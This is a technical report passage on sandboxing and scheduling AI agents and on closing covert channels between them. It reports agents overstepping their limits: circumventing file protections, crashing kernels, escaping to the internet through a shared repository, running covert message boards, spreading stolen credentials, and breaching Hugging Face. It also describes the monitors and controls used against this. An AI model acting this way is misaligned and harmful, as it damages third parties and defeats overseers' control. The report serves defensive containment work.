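Alex Zenla, Edera's founder and chief technology officer, told LinuxInsider that when thousands of agents share a kernel, each tenant is another potential attacker on it. She considers a shared kernel unfit as a security boundary. Her company sells the alternative, but Wang and Zheng, whose Sandlock relies on a shared kernel, also recommend microVMs when tenants may be hostile. AISI puts its test containers inside hardened virtual machines for the same reason. The case against sharing a kernel is therefore strong when agents may attack each other. The breakouts from misconfigured containers are weaker evidence, because better configuration would have prevented them.

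Start-up time is a weak argument against virtual machines if each one lasts for a whole task. The tests by Wang and Zheng, Moore and Zenla, and Bodea and colleagues give these times:

| Environment | Start-up time | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock process | 6 ms | Ryzen 5 5500U, 2026 |
| Container | About 30 ms | Two EPYC 9654, 2025 |
| Agent in Omega | About 100 ms | Two EPYC 9654, 2025 |
| Docker container | About 260 ms | Ryzen 5 5500U, 2026 |
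| Docker container | 381 ms | Edera, 2025 |
| Edera virtual machine | 1,121 ms | Edera, 2025 |
| Conventional virtual machine | 6.5 s | Two EPYC 9654, 2025 |
| Confidential virtual machine | 18 s | Two EPYC 9654, 2025 |

The tests measured different things, which may explain why the container times vary so much. Wang and Zheng also list about 100 ms for Firecracker and 200 ms for gVisor, but don't describe a test that produced those figures.

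Edera's extra 740 ms is about 0.1% of a ten-minute task. If every tool call started a new virtual machine, an agent working at the median Harvard pace would lose 2.6 seconds a minute, or about 4% of its time, and much more during a busy phase. An operator can avoid this by keeping one virtual machine for the whole task and running each command in a process sandbox, such as Sandlock, inside it.

The extra memory is harder to avoid, but agents of the same tenant can share a virtual machine. Suppose each host in the illustrative fleet runs ten agents from each of the five tenants. With containers alone, an agent that breaks the kernel can reach 49 others, 40 of which belong to other tenants. With one virtual machine per tenant and containers inside it, the agent can reach only its tenant's nine other agents, unless it also breaks the hypervisor. This arrangement is reasonable when a tenant's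 agents already work with the same data. An agent that installs unfamiliar packages should still have its own virtual machine, especially if the agents it would otherwise share with hold credentials it doesn't need.

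## Sharing processors and memory on one host

All the sandboxes on a host share its processors and memory, even when each agent has its own virtual machine. An operator can reserve enough for each sandbox's busiest moment, but then most of the machine sits idle. The alternative is overcommitment, admitting sandboxes whose configured resources add up to more than the host has.

Overcommitment becomes more attractive as models get cheaper. Li and colleagues, who developed TideSand, calculated the cost of running agents on a set of command-line tasks. Sandboxes made up 16.4% of the total with GPT-6 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna, whose tokens cost a twentieth as much.

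### What coding agents use

In February 2026, *AgentCgroup* reported measurements from 144 runs of coding tasks. The agent program, Claude Code, ran 111 tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each task ran in its own container without resource limits, and the researchers recorded its processor and memory use every second.

The agent program needed about 185 MB of memory. Tool calls such as running tests or installing packages typically raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB for one or two seconds. In the most extreme task, which involved a medical-imaging library, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, or 15.4 times the average. Average processor use was 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM.

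Memory therefore limits how many of these agents fit on a host. If the operator reserves each agent's peak of 2–4 GB, 128 GB is enough for 32–64 agents, which would use less than 36% of the test machine's 24 cores. Between bursts, 64 agents need only about 12 GB in total.

The operator could fit more agents by reserving less memory for undemanding tasks, since peak memory ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB. But it is hard to know in advance which tasks those are. The number of rounds in a task barely predicted its peak memory. In three runs of one task, the agent wrote three different solutions and took between 222 and 402 seconds. Memory can also build up during a task. In at least 85% of tasks, the agent ran the same test command three or more times in a row, and in the worst case earlier attempts left 502 MB in use.

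These figures come from one agent program and one set of tasks, but larger systems show a similar pattern. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of the sandboxes in DeepSeek's production system used at most 5% of their requested processor capacity on average. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform were also mostly idle, with short bursts of activity. That study had only one sample per minute, which is too coarse to show the true height of a two-second burst.

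The processor can be the bottleneck instead of memory. Agents that try to make programs faster run many demanding calculations, and in one such workload Li and colleagues measured processor use that peaked at 25 times a sandbox's average. An operator therefore has to watch both processor and memory use.

### Why a single memory limit fails

A container's control group can have two memory limits. If a group reaches its hard limit and the kernel can't free enough memory, the kernel kills a process in the group. If a group exceeds its soft limit, the kernel slows its processes but doesn't kill them, and tries to reclaim memory, for example by discarding cached file data.

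A hard memory limit either makes some agents' tasks fail or wastes memory. In the illustrative fleet, an equal share of the host's memory is 2.56 GB per agent. Under that limit, the medical-imaging task would fail because it peaks at 4,060 MB, even if the other 49 agents used only 264 MB each and left about 115 GB free. A 4 GB limit would let the task finish, but reserving that much for every agent would leave over 90% of the reserved memory unused most of the time.

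Killing an agent can also destroy everything it has learned about the task, and a restarted agent may take a different approach. Keeping the conversation in a separate program outside the sandbox avoids this loss, and *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that many systems do this. An out-of-memory error then kills the running command and erases whatever the sandbox hadn't saved, though the agent may still have to repeat a lot of work.

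A soft limit slows processes instead of killing them, but the kernel can't distinguish memory that the agent program always needs from memory that a tool call needs briefly, so it may slow the agent program itself. One threshold also can't suit every command. Git commands added 13.5 MB on average, while the 95th percentile for test runs with Haiku was 518 MB.

Software that watches for memory pressure and adjusts the limits takes tens of milliseconds to react, which *AgentCgroup* describes as too slow. The fastest increase in memory use it recorded was 3 GB a second, or about 150 MB in 50 milliseconds. An increase of that size could exhaust the memory on a host that is almost full, but a modest reserve of free memory would absorb it.

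Hard limits can affect results even when most agents keep running. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports tests of the same Claude model on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. When the system killed any container that exceeded its recommended resources, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. The failure rate fell to 2.1% with a limit three times as high and to 0.5% with no limit.

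The share of tasks solved rose by six percentage points between the strictest setting and no limit. Nearly four of those points came from raising the limit beyond three times the recommended resources, where agents could use approaches that need more memory, such as installing large libraries. Below that level, most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. A tight limit therefore prevents less work from being completed than one would expect from the number of crashes, but it does rule out some valid solutions.

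Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the hard limit separately. On a 128 GB host with 50 agents, the operator could guarantee each agent 1 GB and set the hard limit at 3 GB. The guarantees add up to 50 GB and the hard limits to 150 GB, so the host is overcommitted. The operator then has to decide what happens when too many agents exceed their guarantees at once.

### Limits for each tool call

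AgentCgroup, the system that grew out of these measurements, gives each tool call its own limit. It intercepts every shell command and puts it in a temporary control group inside the agent's own group. Before a call, the agent can declare whether the call is likely to need a little memory or a lot, and AgentCgroup sets the soft limit accordingly.

When memory runs short, small programs loaded into the kernel slow low-priority calls, and freeze them if that isn't enough. A frozen process can resume later from the same state. If the kernel kills a call anyway, the agent gets a message with the call's peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller. This could work well with a cooperative agent, but an agent has little reason to declare a low memory need if declaring a high one gets it more.

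A small test of AgentCgroup replayed the recorded memory use of three tasks at 50 times their original speed. The high-priority task peaked at 421 MB and the two low-priority tasks at 406 MB each, for a combined 1,233 MB, but only 1,100 MB was available. Without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the low-priority processes. With it, all three tasks finished, and the high-priority one took only 2.8% longer. In another run, with 1,300 MB available, AgentCgroup reduced the high-priority task's 95th-percentile memory allocation delay from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

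The result depends on a single process that survived in one setup but not the other. Demand exceeded memory by only 12%, so a short delay was enough to keep the peaks apart. A short delay might not work with dozens of agents that hold memory between calls. The replay reproduced only memory use. No live agent declared its needs or reacted to a message, so that part of the design is untested.

### Tool-call fidelity and goodput

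A tool call that is slowed down can still finish, but it takes longer. The delay matters little to an agent that is only checking whether a test passes, unless the test has a time limit, but much more to one that is trying to make a program faster. Suppose the old version of a program takes 12 seconds on ten cores and the new version takes 10 seconds. If other agents leave only six cores free during the second measurement, the new version could take nearly 17 seconds, and the agent would discard a real improvement.

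Li and colleagues define tool-call fidelity as how closely a call's result and running time match those on a machine without contention. They argue that operators should maximise goodput, the rate at which agents successfully complete tasks whose tool calls meet a stated fidelity requirement. Doubling the number of agents on a host may lower goodput if it distorts most of their measurements.

TideSand, which Li and colleagues presented in November 2026, holds a tool call back until the host has room for it. It does this because a delay during the call would become part of the measurement, while a delay before the call starts looks to the agent like a slow answer from the model and so doesn't reduce fidelity.

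### How TideSand admits a tool call

TideSand places a proxy, a program that relays messages, between the agent and the model. It handles each tool call as follows:

1. The proxy recognises a tool call in the model's answer and holds that part of the answer back. File reads and edits don't have to wait for processor capacity, but shell commands do.
2. The scheduler predicts how many cores the call will need. It takes the highest peak from the sandbox's last three demanding calls, after smoothing out very short spikes. If the sandbox has no history, it uses the median peak on the host.
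3. If the prediction is at least half of the sandbox's configured limit, the scheduler reserves the whole limit. Otherwise it reserves the predicted amount. It also predicts how much data the call will move between processor and memory.
4. When both reservations fit, the proxy releases the answer and the agent runs the call. If they don't fit, the call waits in a queue, and smaller calls behind it may go first.

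The call can start when both of these conditions hold:

U_c + P_c + r_c ≤ αC

U_b + P_b + r_b ≤ βB

The first line covers processor cores (c) and the second covers memory bandwidth (b), the rate at which data moves to and from memory. The table defines the symbols and gives a worked example. In the example, α and β are set to TideSand's defaults, the 56 cores match the test machine, and the other values are invented.

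| Symbol | Meaning | Cores | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, B | Total capacity | 56 | 200 GB/s |
| α, β | Share of capacity the scheduler will fill | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| U_c, U_b | Measured use by all sandboxes | 26 | 110 GB/s |
| P_c, P_b | Recent reservations that don't yet show up in measured use | 5 | 10 GB/s |
| r_c, r_b | Reservation for the waiting call | 8 | 20 GB/s |
| | Left side of the condition | 39 | 140 GB/s |
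| | Right side of the condition | 39.2 | 160 GB/s |

In the example, the sandbox has a limit of eight cores and its last three peaks were 2.1, 4.6 and 3.0 cores. The prediction of 4.6 cores is more than half the limit, so the scheduler reserves all eight cores. Both conditions hold, so the call starts.

P_c covers calls that started within the last ten seconds. For each one, the scheduler counts the part of the reservation that the sandbox isn't using yet, or zero if usage exceeds the reservation. Here, one recent call reserved eight cores and uses three, so it adds five. Another reserved two and uses 2.5, so it adds nothing.

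P_c has now risen to 13. If another call with a predicted need of one core arrives immediately afterwards, the left side is 26 + 13 + 1 = 40, so the call has to wait. Without P_c, the scheduler would count only 27 cores in use or requested, and it could admit a whole batch of calls before the first of them showed up in the measurements.

A similar rule controls when a new sandbox may start:

M + m + S ≤ μM_max

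M is the memory in use, m is the median memory of the existing sandboxes, and S is the memory that must soon return from disk to sandboxes whose next call is waiting. M_max is the total memory, and μ is 0.8. If M_max is 112 GiB, the threshold μM_max is 89.6 GiB. If M is 80 GiB, m is 2 GiB and S is 6 GiB, then M + m + S is 88 GiB and the new sandbox may start. The next one would bring the sum to 90 GiB, so it has to wait.

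### When the prediction is wrong

Sandboxes may use more memory after they start. If the host's memory use exceeds 90%, TideSand picks sandboxes that are waiting for the model, starting with those using the most memory, and has the kernel move 80% of each one's memory to disk. When the model's answer arrives with a tool call, TideSand has the kernel load the memory back before releasing the call. Otherwise the call would wait for the disk while running, which would reduce its fidelity.

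Tool calls can also use more processor time than predicted. For some demanding calls, TideSand saves a checkpoint of the sandbox's files and processes while the model is working. If processor use or memory traffic stays above 85% of capacity for three seconds, TideSand stops some of the checkpointed calls, restores their sandboxes and runs them again later. In the tests, it checkpointed 0.6–2.9% of calls and undid at most 0.44%. This took less than 2% of processor time.

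Rolling back a call restores only the sandbox, so rerunning the call could repeat an action on an outside service, as a retry after a timeout could. Calls that change anything outside the sandbox should be exempt from rollback or use an idempotency key.

TideSand also makes checkpoints only for calls that reserve at least half of the sandbox's processor limit. It therefore can't undo a call that it wrongly expected to be light, although it can stop other calls to make room. Such errors are probably common when predictions rely on past calls alone. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a predictor that used only the memory demand of the previous action identified 48.8% of actions that needed more than 1 GiB. One that also used the type of action and the history of the task identified 82.9%. TideSand predicts processor use rather than memory, and it uses three past calls rather than one, so its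 error rate may differ.

### What TideSand achieved

Li and colleagues recorded agents working on three benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They then replayed the tasks on a rented machine with 64 cores and 128 GB of memory, where the sandboxes could use 56 cores and 112 GiB. The model's answers came from the recordings, while the tool calls ran for real, so each policy faced the same sequence of calls.

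The main comparison was with strict reservation, which admits a sandbox only if its full configured resources are free. On AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents speed up algorithms, each sandbox has eight cores and 16 GB of memory, so the machine could run only seven at a time under strict reservation. Another policy, simple overcommitment, admitted sandboxes as long as measured use was below a threshold of 60%, 80% or 100%.

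Li and colleagues measured throughput as the number of tool calls completed per hour. To measure fidelity, they ran each recording five times under strict reservation and took the slowest time for each call as its reference. Fidelity was the share of calls that took less than 10% longer than their reference time, ignoring calls shorter than a second.

Across the six combinations of model and benchmark, TideSand had 3.8–10 times the throughput of strict reservation at similar fidelity. Its fidelity was 7–44% higher than that of the other policies at similar throughput. Simple overcommitment sometimes completed more calls than TideSand, but with more distortion.

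Strict reservation is a weak baseline when far too much is reserved for each sandbox. During one set of scientific tasks, sandboxes under strict reservation used an average of 23% of the processors and never more than a fifth of the memory. Reserving half as much for each sandbox would probably have brought the results closer to TideSand's without a complicated scheduler, though the most demanding calls would have performed worse. Li and colleagues also measured throughput and fidelity separately instead of reporting goodput as they had defined it.

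They then tested whether contention changes benchmark scores. For 32 AlgoTune tasks, they scored the same final program under different policies and compared each reward with the one under strict reservation:

| Policy | Mean change in reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reservation, second run | +1% | 5% |
| TideSand | −4% | 14% |
| Overcommitment | +77% | 278% |

Contention can raise a reward as well as lower it. AlgoTune scores programs by their speed relative to a reference program, so a burst of load from a neighbour that slows the reference could make the agent's program look better than it is.

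Li and colleagues conclude that TideSand reduced the error by a factor of 19, from 77% to 4%. This ratio isn't very reliable. With 32 tasks and a standard deviation of 278%, the standard error of the mean is about 49 percentage points, so a few extreme scores could account for most of the 77%. Positive and negative errors also cancel in a mean. The standard deviations are more informative and support the same conclusion, because rewards varied about 20 times as much under overcommitment as under TideSand. Rewards under TideSand still varied almost three times as much as in a repeated strict run.

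The replays can't show how an agent would respond to a wrong measurement, because the agent's next step was already recorded. A live agent might notice the odd result and repeat the test, or it might build on the error for hours.

### How AgentCgroup fared in other tests

Li and colleagues also compared TideSand with AgentCgroup. AgentCgroup's throughput was within 11% of the most permissive overcommitment policy's. Its fidelity was 52–84%, 9–42% below TideSand's.

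However, this version of AgentCgroup was a port that couldn't create a separate control group for each tool call, so it applied its limits to the whole sandbox. It also simulated the agent's response to feedback by raising a call's priority after 30 seconds of slowing. The port therefore lacked the feature that most distinguishes AgentCgroup from ordinary limits, so the result is better evidence against slowing sandboxes during tool calls than against AgentCgroup itself.

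Zhang and colleagues tested AgentCgroup on a much smaller virtual machine, with four processors and 8 GB of memory. A batch of scientific tasks took 293.4 minutes with AgentCgroup, 43.4 minutes with no special control, and 7.9 minutes with their own system, TenonAgent. A batch of coding tasks took 120.6 minutes with AgentCgroup and 21.3 minutes with TenonAgent.

AgentCgroup probably did so much worse here than in the TideSand tests because of memory. A slowed or frozen call holds on to its memory for longer. On a large host, other agents can usually work around this, but on a small one they may all have to wait. Both comparisons come from teams with a competing system, so an independent test of the original AgentCgroup would be valuable.

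TenonAgent frees memory by shutting down idle sandboxes and rebuilding them when the agent needs them again. It does this only if everything the agent needs later is saved on disk and no required process is still running. In replayed bursts where the tasks' combined peak memory was up to 8.6 times what the host had, every task succeeded. Rebuilding takes time, so keeping the sandbox was faster with a single agent. With 20 agents, the memory held by kept sandboxes slowed everything down and cancelled this advantage.

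### DeepSeek's production system

DeepSeek trains and evaluates agents on DSec, its sandbox platform. According to Huang and colleagues, one unit of the platform has nearly 160 machines, with 30,000 cores and about 250 TB of memory in total, and runs up to 380,000 sandboxes at once. That is about 13 sandboxes per core and 0.66 GB of memory per sandbox. A single machine has run 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs.

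DSec places whole sandboxes on machines but does not control when individual tool calls start. For each new sandbox, a central service picks a few suitable machines at random and chooses the least loaded. That machine then checks its own capacity and can reject the sandbox, and if it does, the service tries another machine. This last check matters because thousands of requests may arrive within a second, before the central service's information is up to date.

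Two measures reduce the memory that microVMs need. Normally, the host and every microVM keep their own copies of the same system files. Sharing the host's copy reduced peak memory by 40.2% in a test, but peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%. The other measure gives the host back memory that a microVM no longer needs. It reduced memory use over time by 21.2% but hardly affected the peak. Sharing files is therefore more useful for increasing the number of sandboxes on a host, because the host must have room for the peak.

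DSec divides sandboxes into latency-sensitive and best-effort ones to protect urgent work. A processor core usually runs two threads at once, which compete for the core's circuits. In a test with a chess-playing agent, best-effort work that used half of the machine made each move take 45.2% longer. Giving the chess agent priority helped by at most 3.4%, because best-effort work could still run on the other thread of the same core. Also keeping best-effort work off that thread reduced the slowdown to 17.3%.

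A call that takes 17.3% longer has lost fidelity by Li and colleagues' standard, but Huang and colleagues consider the slowdown tolerable. Their view is reasonable for training tasks scored on whether tests pass. The same slowdown would be too large for an agent that measures small improvements in speed. The simple overcommitment policy in the TideSand tests resembled DSec's admission rule but lacked DSec's processor classes, so the tests don't show how well DSec would have done.

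DSec can also pause sandboxes when another job interrupts the training run that uses them. It freezes containers and moves their memory to disk, and it saves the state of microVMs and shuts them down. Park and colleagues found that suspending sandboxes still has too much overhead to do aggressively. It makes much more sense when a training run stops for a long time than when an agent waits a few seconds for the model.

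The four systems differ in what they control:

| System | What it decides | When the host runs short |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCgroup | The soft limit for each tool call | Slows, then freezes low-priority calls |
| TideSand | When each tool call may start | Moves idle memory to disk; undoes some calls |
| TenonAgent | When each action may start and whether an idle sandbox stays | Shuts down idle sandboxes; pauses those that are growing |
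| DSec | Which machine accepts a new sandbox | Refuses new sandboxes; best-effort work gives way |

### Contention control is not protection against attack

All four systems deal with accidental interference between agents. None of the teams measured how well its scheduling works against an agent that deliberately tries to starve its neighbours, and overcommitment makes such starvation easier. If 100 AlgoTune sandboxes on a 56-core machine each have a limit of eight cores, their limits add up to 800 cores. One runaway agent can take a seventh of the machine, and seven can take all of it without exceeding their limits.

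The schedulers may even favour demanding agents. TideSand reserves more resources for a sandbox that has recently used a lot, and its queue doesn't distinguish between tenants. A tenant with many heavy calls can therefore delay other tenants' calls, although the calls that do run should keep their fidelity.

Operators can limit this by nesting control groups, as with nested rate limits. Suppose each of the five tenants on a host in the illustrative fleet has a guarantee of 16 GB and a hard limit of 64 GB for its ten agents together. If all of one tenant's agents use too much memory at once, they can take at most half of the host's 128 GB, which leaves the other four tenants their guaranteed 16 GB each. Within a tenant, a scheduler such as TideSand can divide the memory and processors more efficiently.

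Many of the failures at DeepSeek had little to do with competition for processors or memory. One agent searched every file it could reach and triggered a kernel bug that crashed the system. Another was supposed to attack a separate test machine, but ran its commands in its own container and crashed the kernel there. A third tried to get around the rules that protected certain files, which damaged the file system and forced it to shut down. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also reports that agents deleted critical programs and sometimes the entire file system.

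DeepSeek responded with stricter rules on which files, internal connections and network addresses each sandbox may use. It runs its containers inside virtual machines. It can also keep different users' sandboxes apart so that a kernel crash affects fewer people, but then fewer sandboxes fit on each machine. Huang and colleagues warn that the access rules are not a general defence against destructive behaviour such as triggering kernel bugs.

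In another case, a command that never stopped printing filled tens of gigabytes of storage because DSec was saving all its output. AgentCgroup and TideSand wouldn't have prevented this, since they manage processors and memory but not disk space. An operator needs a separate storage quota for each sandbox, and the quota should also cover the logs that the platform keeps for the agent.

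## Shared services as channels between agents

Two agents in separate virtual machines can still exchange information if both use the same outside service. If one agent uploads a file to a package repository and another agent on a different host lists the repository's contents, the first has sent the second a message, even though both sandboxes worked as intended. A sandbox controls which services its agent can reach, but not what those services show to other agents.

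### Noninterference

In 1982, the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a property called noninterference, which gives a precise test for such channels. Agent A does not interfere with agent B if nothing A does makes any difference to what B observes. To apply the test, take any sequence h of actions by all the agents, and delete A's actions from it to get h′. Noninterference requires that, for every possible h,

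what B observes after h = what B observes after h′.

A single sequence that breaks this rule proves that a channel exists. The rule is also directional, so an operator can let its own staff add packages for agents to read and still require that agents have no effect on each other.

Most shared services fail the test:

| Shared service | What agent A does | What agent B may observe |
|---|---|---|
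| Package repository | Uploads a package, or requests one that the repository doesn't have yet | A new entry |
| Cache | Looks something up | A faster answer to the same lookup, as with cached model text |
| Memory store | Saves a note | The note among its own search results |
| Queue | Submits many jobs | A longer wait |

Only two of these examples involve writing in the ordinary sense. An agent with read-only access can still send a signal if its reads change the service in a way that other agents notice.

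A rate limit can itself be a channel. If two agents draw permits from the same bucket, either can signal the other by emptying it, because the other's next request will be refused. Separate buckets prevent this only if neither agent can borrow the other's unused permits, so some capacity stays idle. Complete noninterference would require fixed shares of every resource, which would waste too much capacity for most operators. It is more practical to close the channels that can carry a lot of information and limit how much the rest can carry.

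### How a package repository became a message board

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a channel of this kind. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a research environment in which every run had its own container. The containers had no direct access to public package sites and instead installed software from an internal repository that ran JFrog's Artifactory. Many of them used the same credential by design. Unlike the containers, the repository could reach the internet, because it had to download packages. In most of these runs, the agents were not allowed to communicate, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

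| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note in the repository asking for a file that its task needs. Other agents start finding such notes the next day. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the repository. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices both the messages and the internet access. |
| June 27 | An alert leads on-call staff to the message board. They advise that the evaluation doesn't have to stop. |
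| July 4 | Sustained activity by agents makes the repository unavailable. |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI takes the repository offline, removes the shared credential from new runs, blocks some types of request and rebuilds the service. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board in the rebuilt repository. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, which it connects to the breach the next day. |

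The first message board relied on a shared credential that let agents write files to the repository and read what others had written. This didn't require a security flaw, because the design itself violated noninterference. The agents all used the same credential, so it also couldn't be used to tell which run had written what.

The later steps depended on flaws, some previously unknown, but the design made those flaws much more damaging. On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls stopped it. The agent then got out through the repository.

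The fixes of July 5–6 dealt with the credential and the flaw that OpenAI had found. But all the runs still shared one repository, which could reach the internet and accepted some changes without a credential. The rebuild erased the old message board only as a side effect. On-call staff had found the board a week earlier, but the leaders of the response didn't know how important the agents' messages were, so they repaired the damaged server without closing the channel between agents.

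*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their account, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked.

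The agents averaged about 58 messages and files each over five days, far too few to trigger an ordinary per-agent rate limit. But agents that only install packages have no reason to write to a repository, so the operator could have set an alarm for the first write.

The agents looked for help mainly because many had tasks they couldn't solve. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board, which made them available to all the other agents. During the Hugging Face breach, agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

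A writable store can also connect agents that never run at the same time. On July 19, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the repository's cache and used it to regain administrator access.

A rate limit on each run might have prevented the outage on July 4. But the outage led OpenAI to investigate, so an unmonitored limit could have delayed the discovery. A rate limiter on a shared service should therefore alert staff when an agent repeatedly hits the limit.

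### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI then removed Artifactory from this research environment, required all workloads there to run in microVMs, and at first blocked all their outbound connections.

The technical report, published in August, sets out longer-term changes. High-risk runs are no longer allowed any route to the live internet, either directly or through another service. They must run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these runs can still reach.

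Automated monitors now read the models' reasoning and actions and alert staff to severe problems at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the run. OpenAI says this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its detection methods with hindsight about this incident, so the methods might do worse on a new one.

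In another failure on September 20, an agent in a training environment that should have been offline reached the internet and sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and nobody stopped it manually for more than two hours. An agent limited to 60 actions a minute could take 7,200 actions in two hours. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until October 1.

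OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes its next changes. Its most advanced models now train without live internet access, using an "offline world" of stored web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that only authorised agents may communicate. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it now uses large-scale attacks by its own test agents to help decide whether training is safe enough to proceed. Those agents found no easy way to reach the internet without the monitors detecting it.

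By November, OpenAI could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). That would have made a big difference in September, but the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. OpenAI does not claim that its environments are impossible to breach.

OpenAI says that these measures have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, according to profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*.

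### Read-only mirrors

A read-only mirror is a copy of approved packages that agents can download but not change. A separate process that agents can't reach adds new packages. If it does this on a fixed schedule, the mirror's contents don't depend on anything the agents do, so agents can't use them to send messages.

A package mirror that fetches missing packages on request is a channel between agents, because one agent's request creates an entry that another can look for. The mirror should also hide its download records. Wijk and colleagues report that agents in OpenAI's evaluation noticed that others were running in parallel when they saw traces of packages being downloaded.

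The main drawback is that some packages will be missing or out of date. If staff update the mirror once a day, an agent that needs a missing package waits 12 hours on average, even if they approve the package immediately. Missing material also gives agents a reason to look for a way around the restrictions, and OpenAI's first message board began with a request for a missing file. The operator should therefore check that the mirror contains what each task needs, and give agents a way to report a task they can't complete.

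### A credential for each run

If every run has its own credential, the operator can see which run wrote what, apply a separate rate limit to each run, and block one run without stopping the others. Each credential should expire when its run ends and allow only what the task needs. The service must also refuse requests without a credential.

Giving each run its own credentials doesn't close a channel if both runs can still access the same folder. Agents can also pass credentials to each other, as they did in the OpenAI incident. The service can make a copied credential useless by accepting it only from the sandbox it was issued to.

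If the 200 agents in the illustrative fleet each run ten sessions a day, the operator needs 2,000 credentials a day. Software has to issue and revoke them, and this software becomes another shared service that agents might attack.

### Separate namespaces

A namespace is a private section of a store. If each run has its own, a file written by an agent in one run doesn't appear when an agent in another run lists or searches the store. The server has to choose the namespace from the run's credential. If it relied on a name in the request, an agent could ask for another run's namespace.

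Private copies can take up a lot of space. If each of the 200 agents needs the same 500 MB of packages, one common copy takes 0.5 GB and 200 private copies take 100 GB. The operator can avoid most of this duplication by having the agents share one read-only copy and giving each agent a private layer for its changes. If each agent changes 20 MB, the total is 4.5 GB.

The loss is greater for memory stores, because agents can no longer learn from each other's notes. An operator could have a person or an automated check copy useful notes into a common read-only section. That reopens a channel, but a slow one that the operator controls. Operators can also give each task, rather than each agent, its own namespace, so an agent and its sub-agents can share files.

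### Destination allowlists

A destination allowlist lists the only network addresses a sandbox may contact. This is a sensible default, but it protects less than a short list suggests. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that an agent that takes over a listed service also gains access to everything that service can reach. OpenAI's containers could contact the repository, which could contact the internet, so the containers were two steps from the internet. GitLab sells software development tools, but its argument doesn't depend on them.

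The operator therefore has to check what each listed service can itself reach. If a repository needs new packages, a separate machine can download them and copy them over, so the repository has no outbound connections.

Every remaining exception to network isolation is a risk. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI kept some connections to services for metrics, logging and authentication. Its test agents then found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services that gave limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI responded by patching software and tightening network restrictions.

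An allowlist also doesn't necessarily distinguish reading from writing. The agents that posted on the German wiki DSEwiki were meant to have read but not write access to the internet, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They used the wiki to pool answers to a timed research task. This account is preliminary, and the independent researchers who wrote it could see only the posts, so they inferred what OpenAI had permitted. Still, the case suggests that when agents can read the whole web, it is very hard to ensure they can't write anywhere on it.

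Stored pages avoid this problem, but they go out of date and can't reproduce every live service. Full physical separation has even greater drawbacks. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said it would require research teams at data centres around the world and questioned whether the extra security would be worth it.

### Brokered messages

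Agents that need to cooperate can send messages through a broker, a program that decides which messages to deliver. For each message, the broker does the following:

1. It identifies the sender from its credential and checks that the sender may write to this recipient.
2. It checks the message's size and format, and takes a permit from the sender's bucket and from the task's.
3. It records the message and delivers it, labelled as information from another agent and not as an instruction from the user.

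The broker should add little delay. In Bodea and colleagues' Omega system, checking a tool call took about 40 ms, compared with 1.67 seconds for a model call. But the broker is another service that can fail, and agents may try to attack it.

Checking the log also takes work. At ten seconds per message, a person would need 194 hours to read 70,000 messages. If each of the 200 agents in the illustrative fleet can send at most 20 messages a day, the log grows by at most 4,000 messages a day, and a person can read a 5% sample in about half an hour. Software can check the rest for credentials, unusual recipients and signs of coordination between unrelated tasks.

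A label doesn't guarantee that the recipient will treat a message as mere information. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents, so the broker should also restrict what a message can contain. A sub-agent that only has to report "done", "failed" or "need more time" doesn't need to send free text.

### How much a leftover channel can carry

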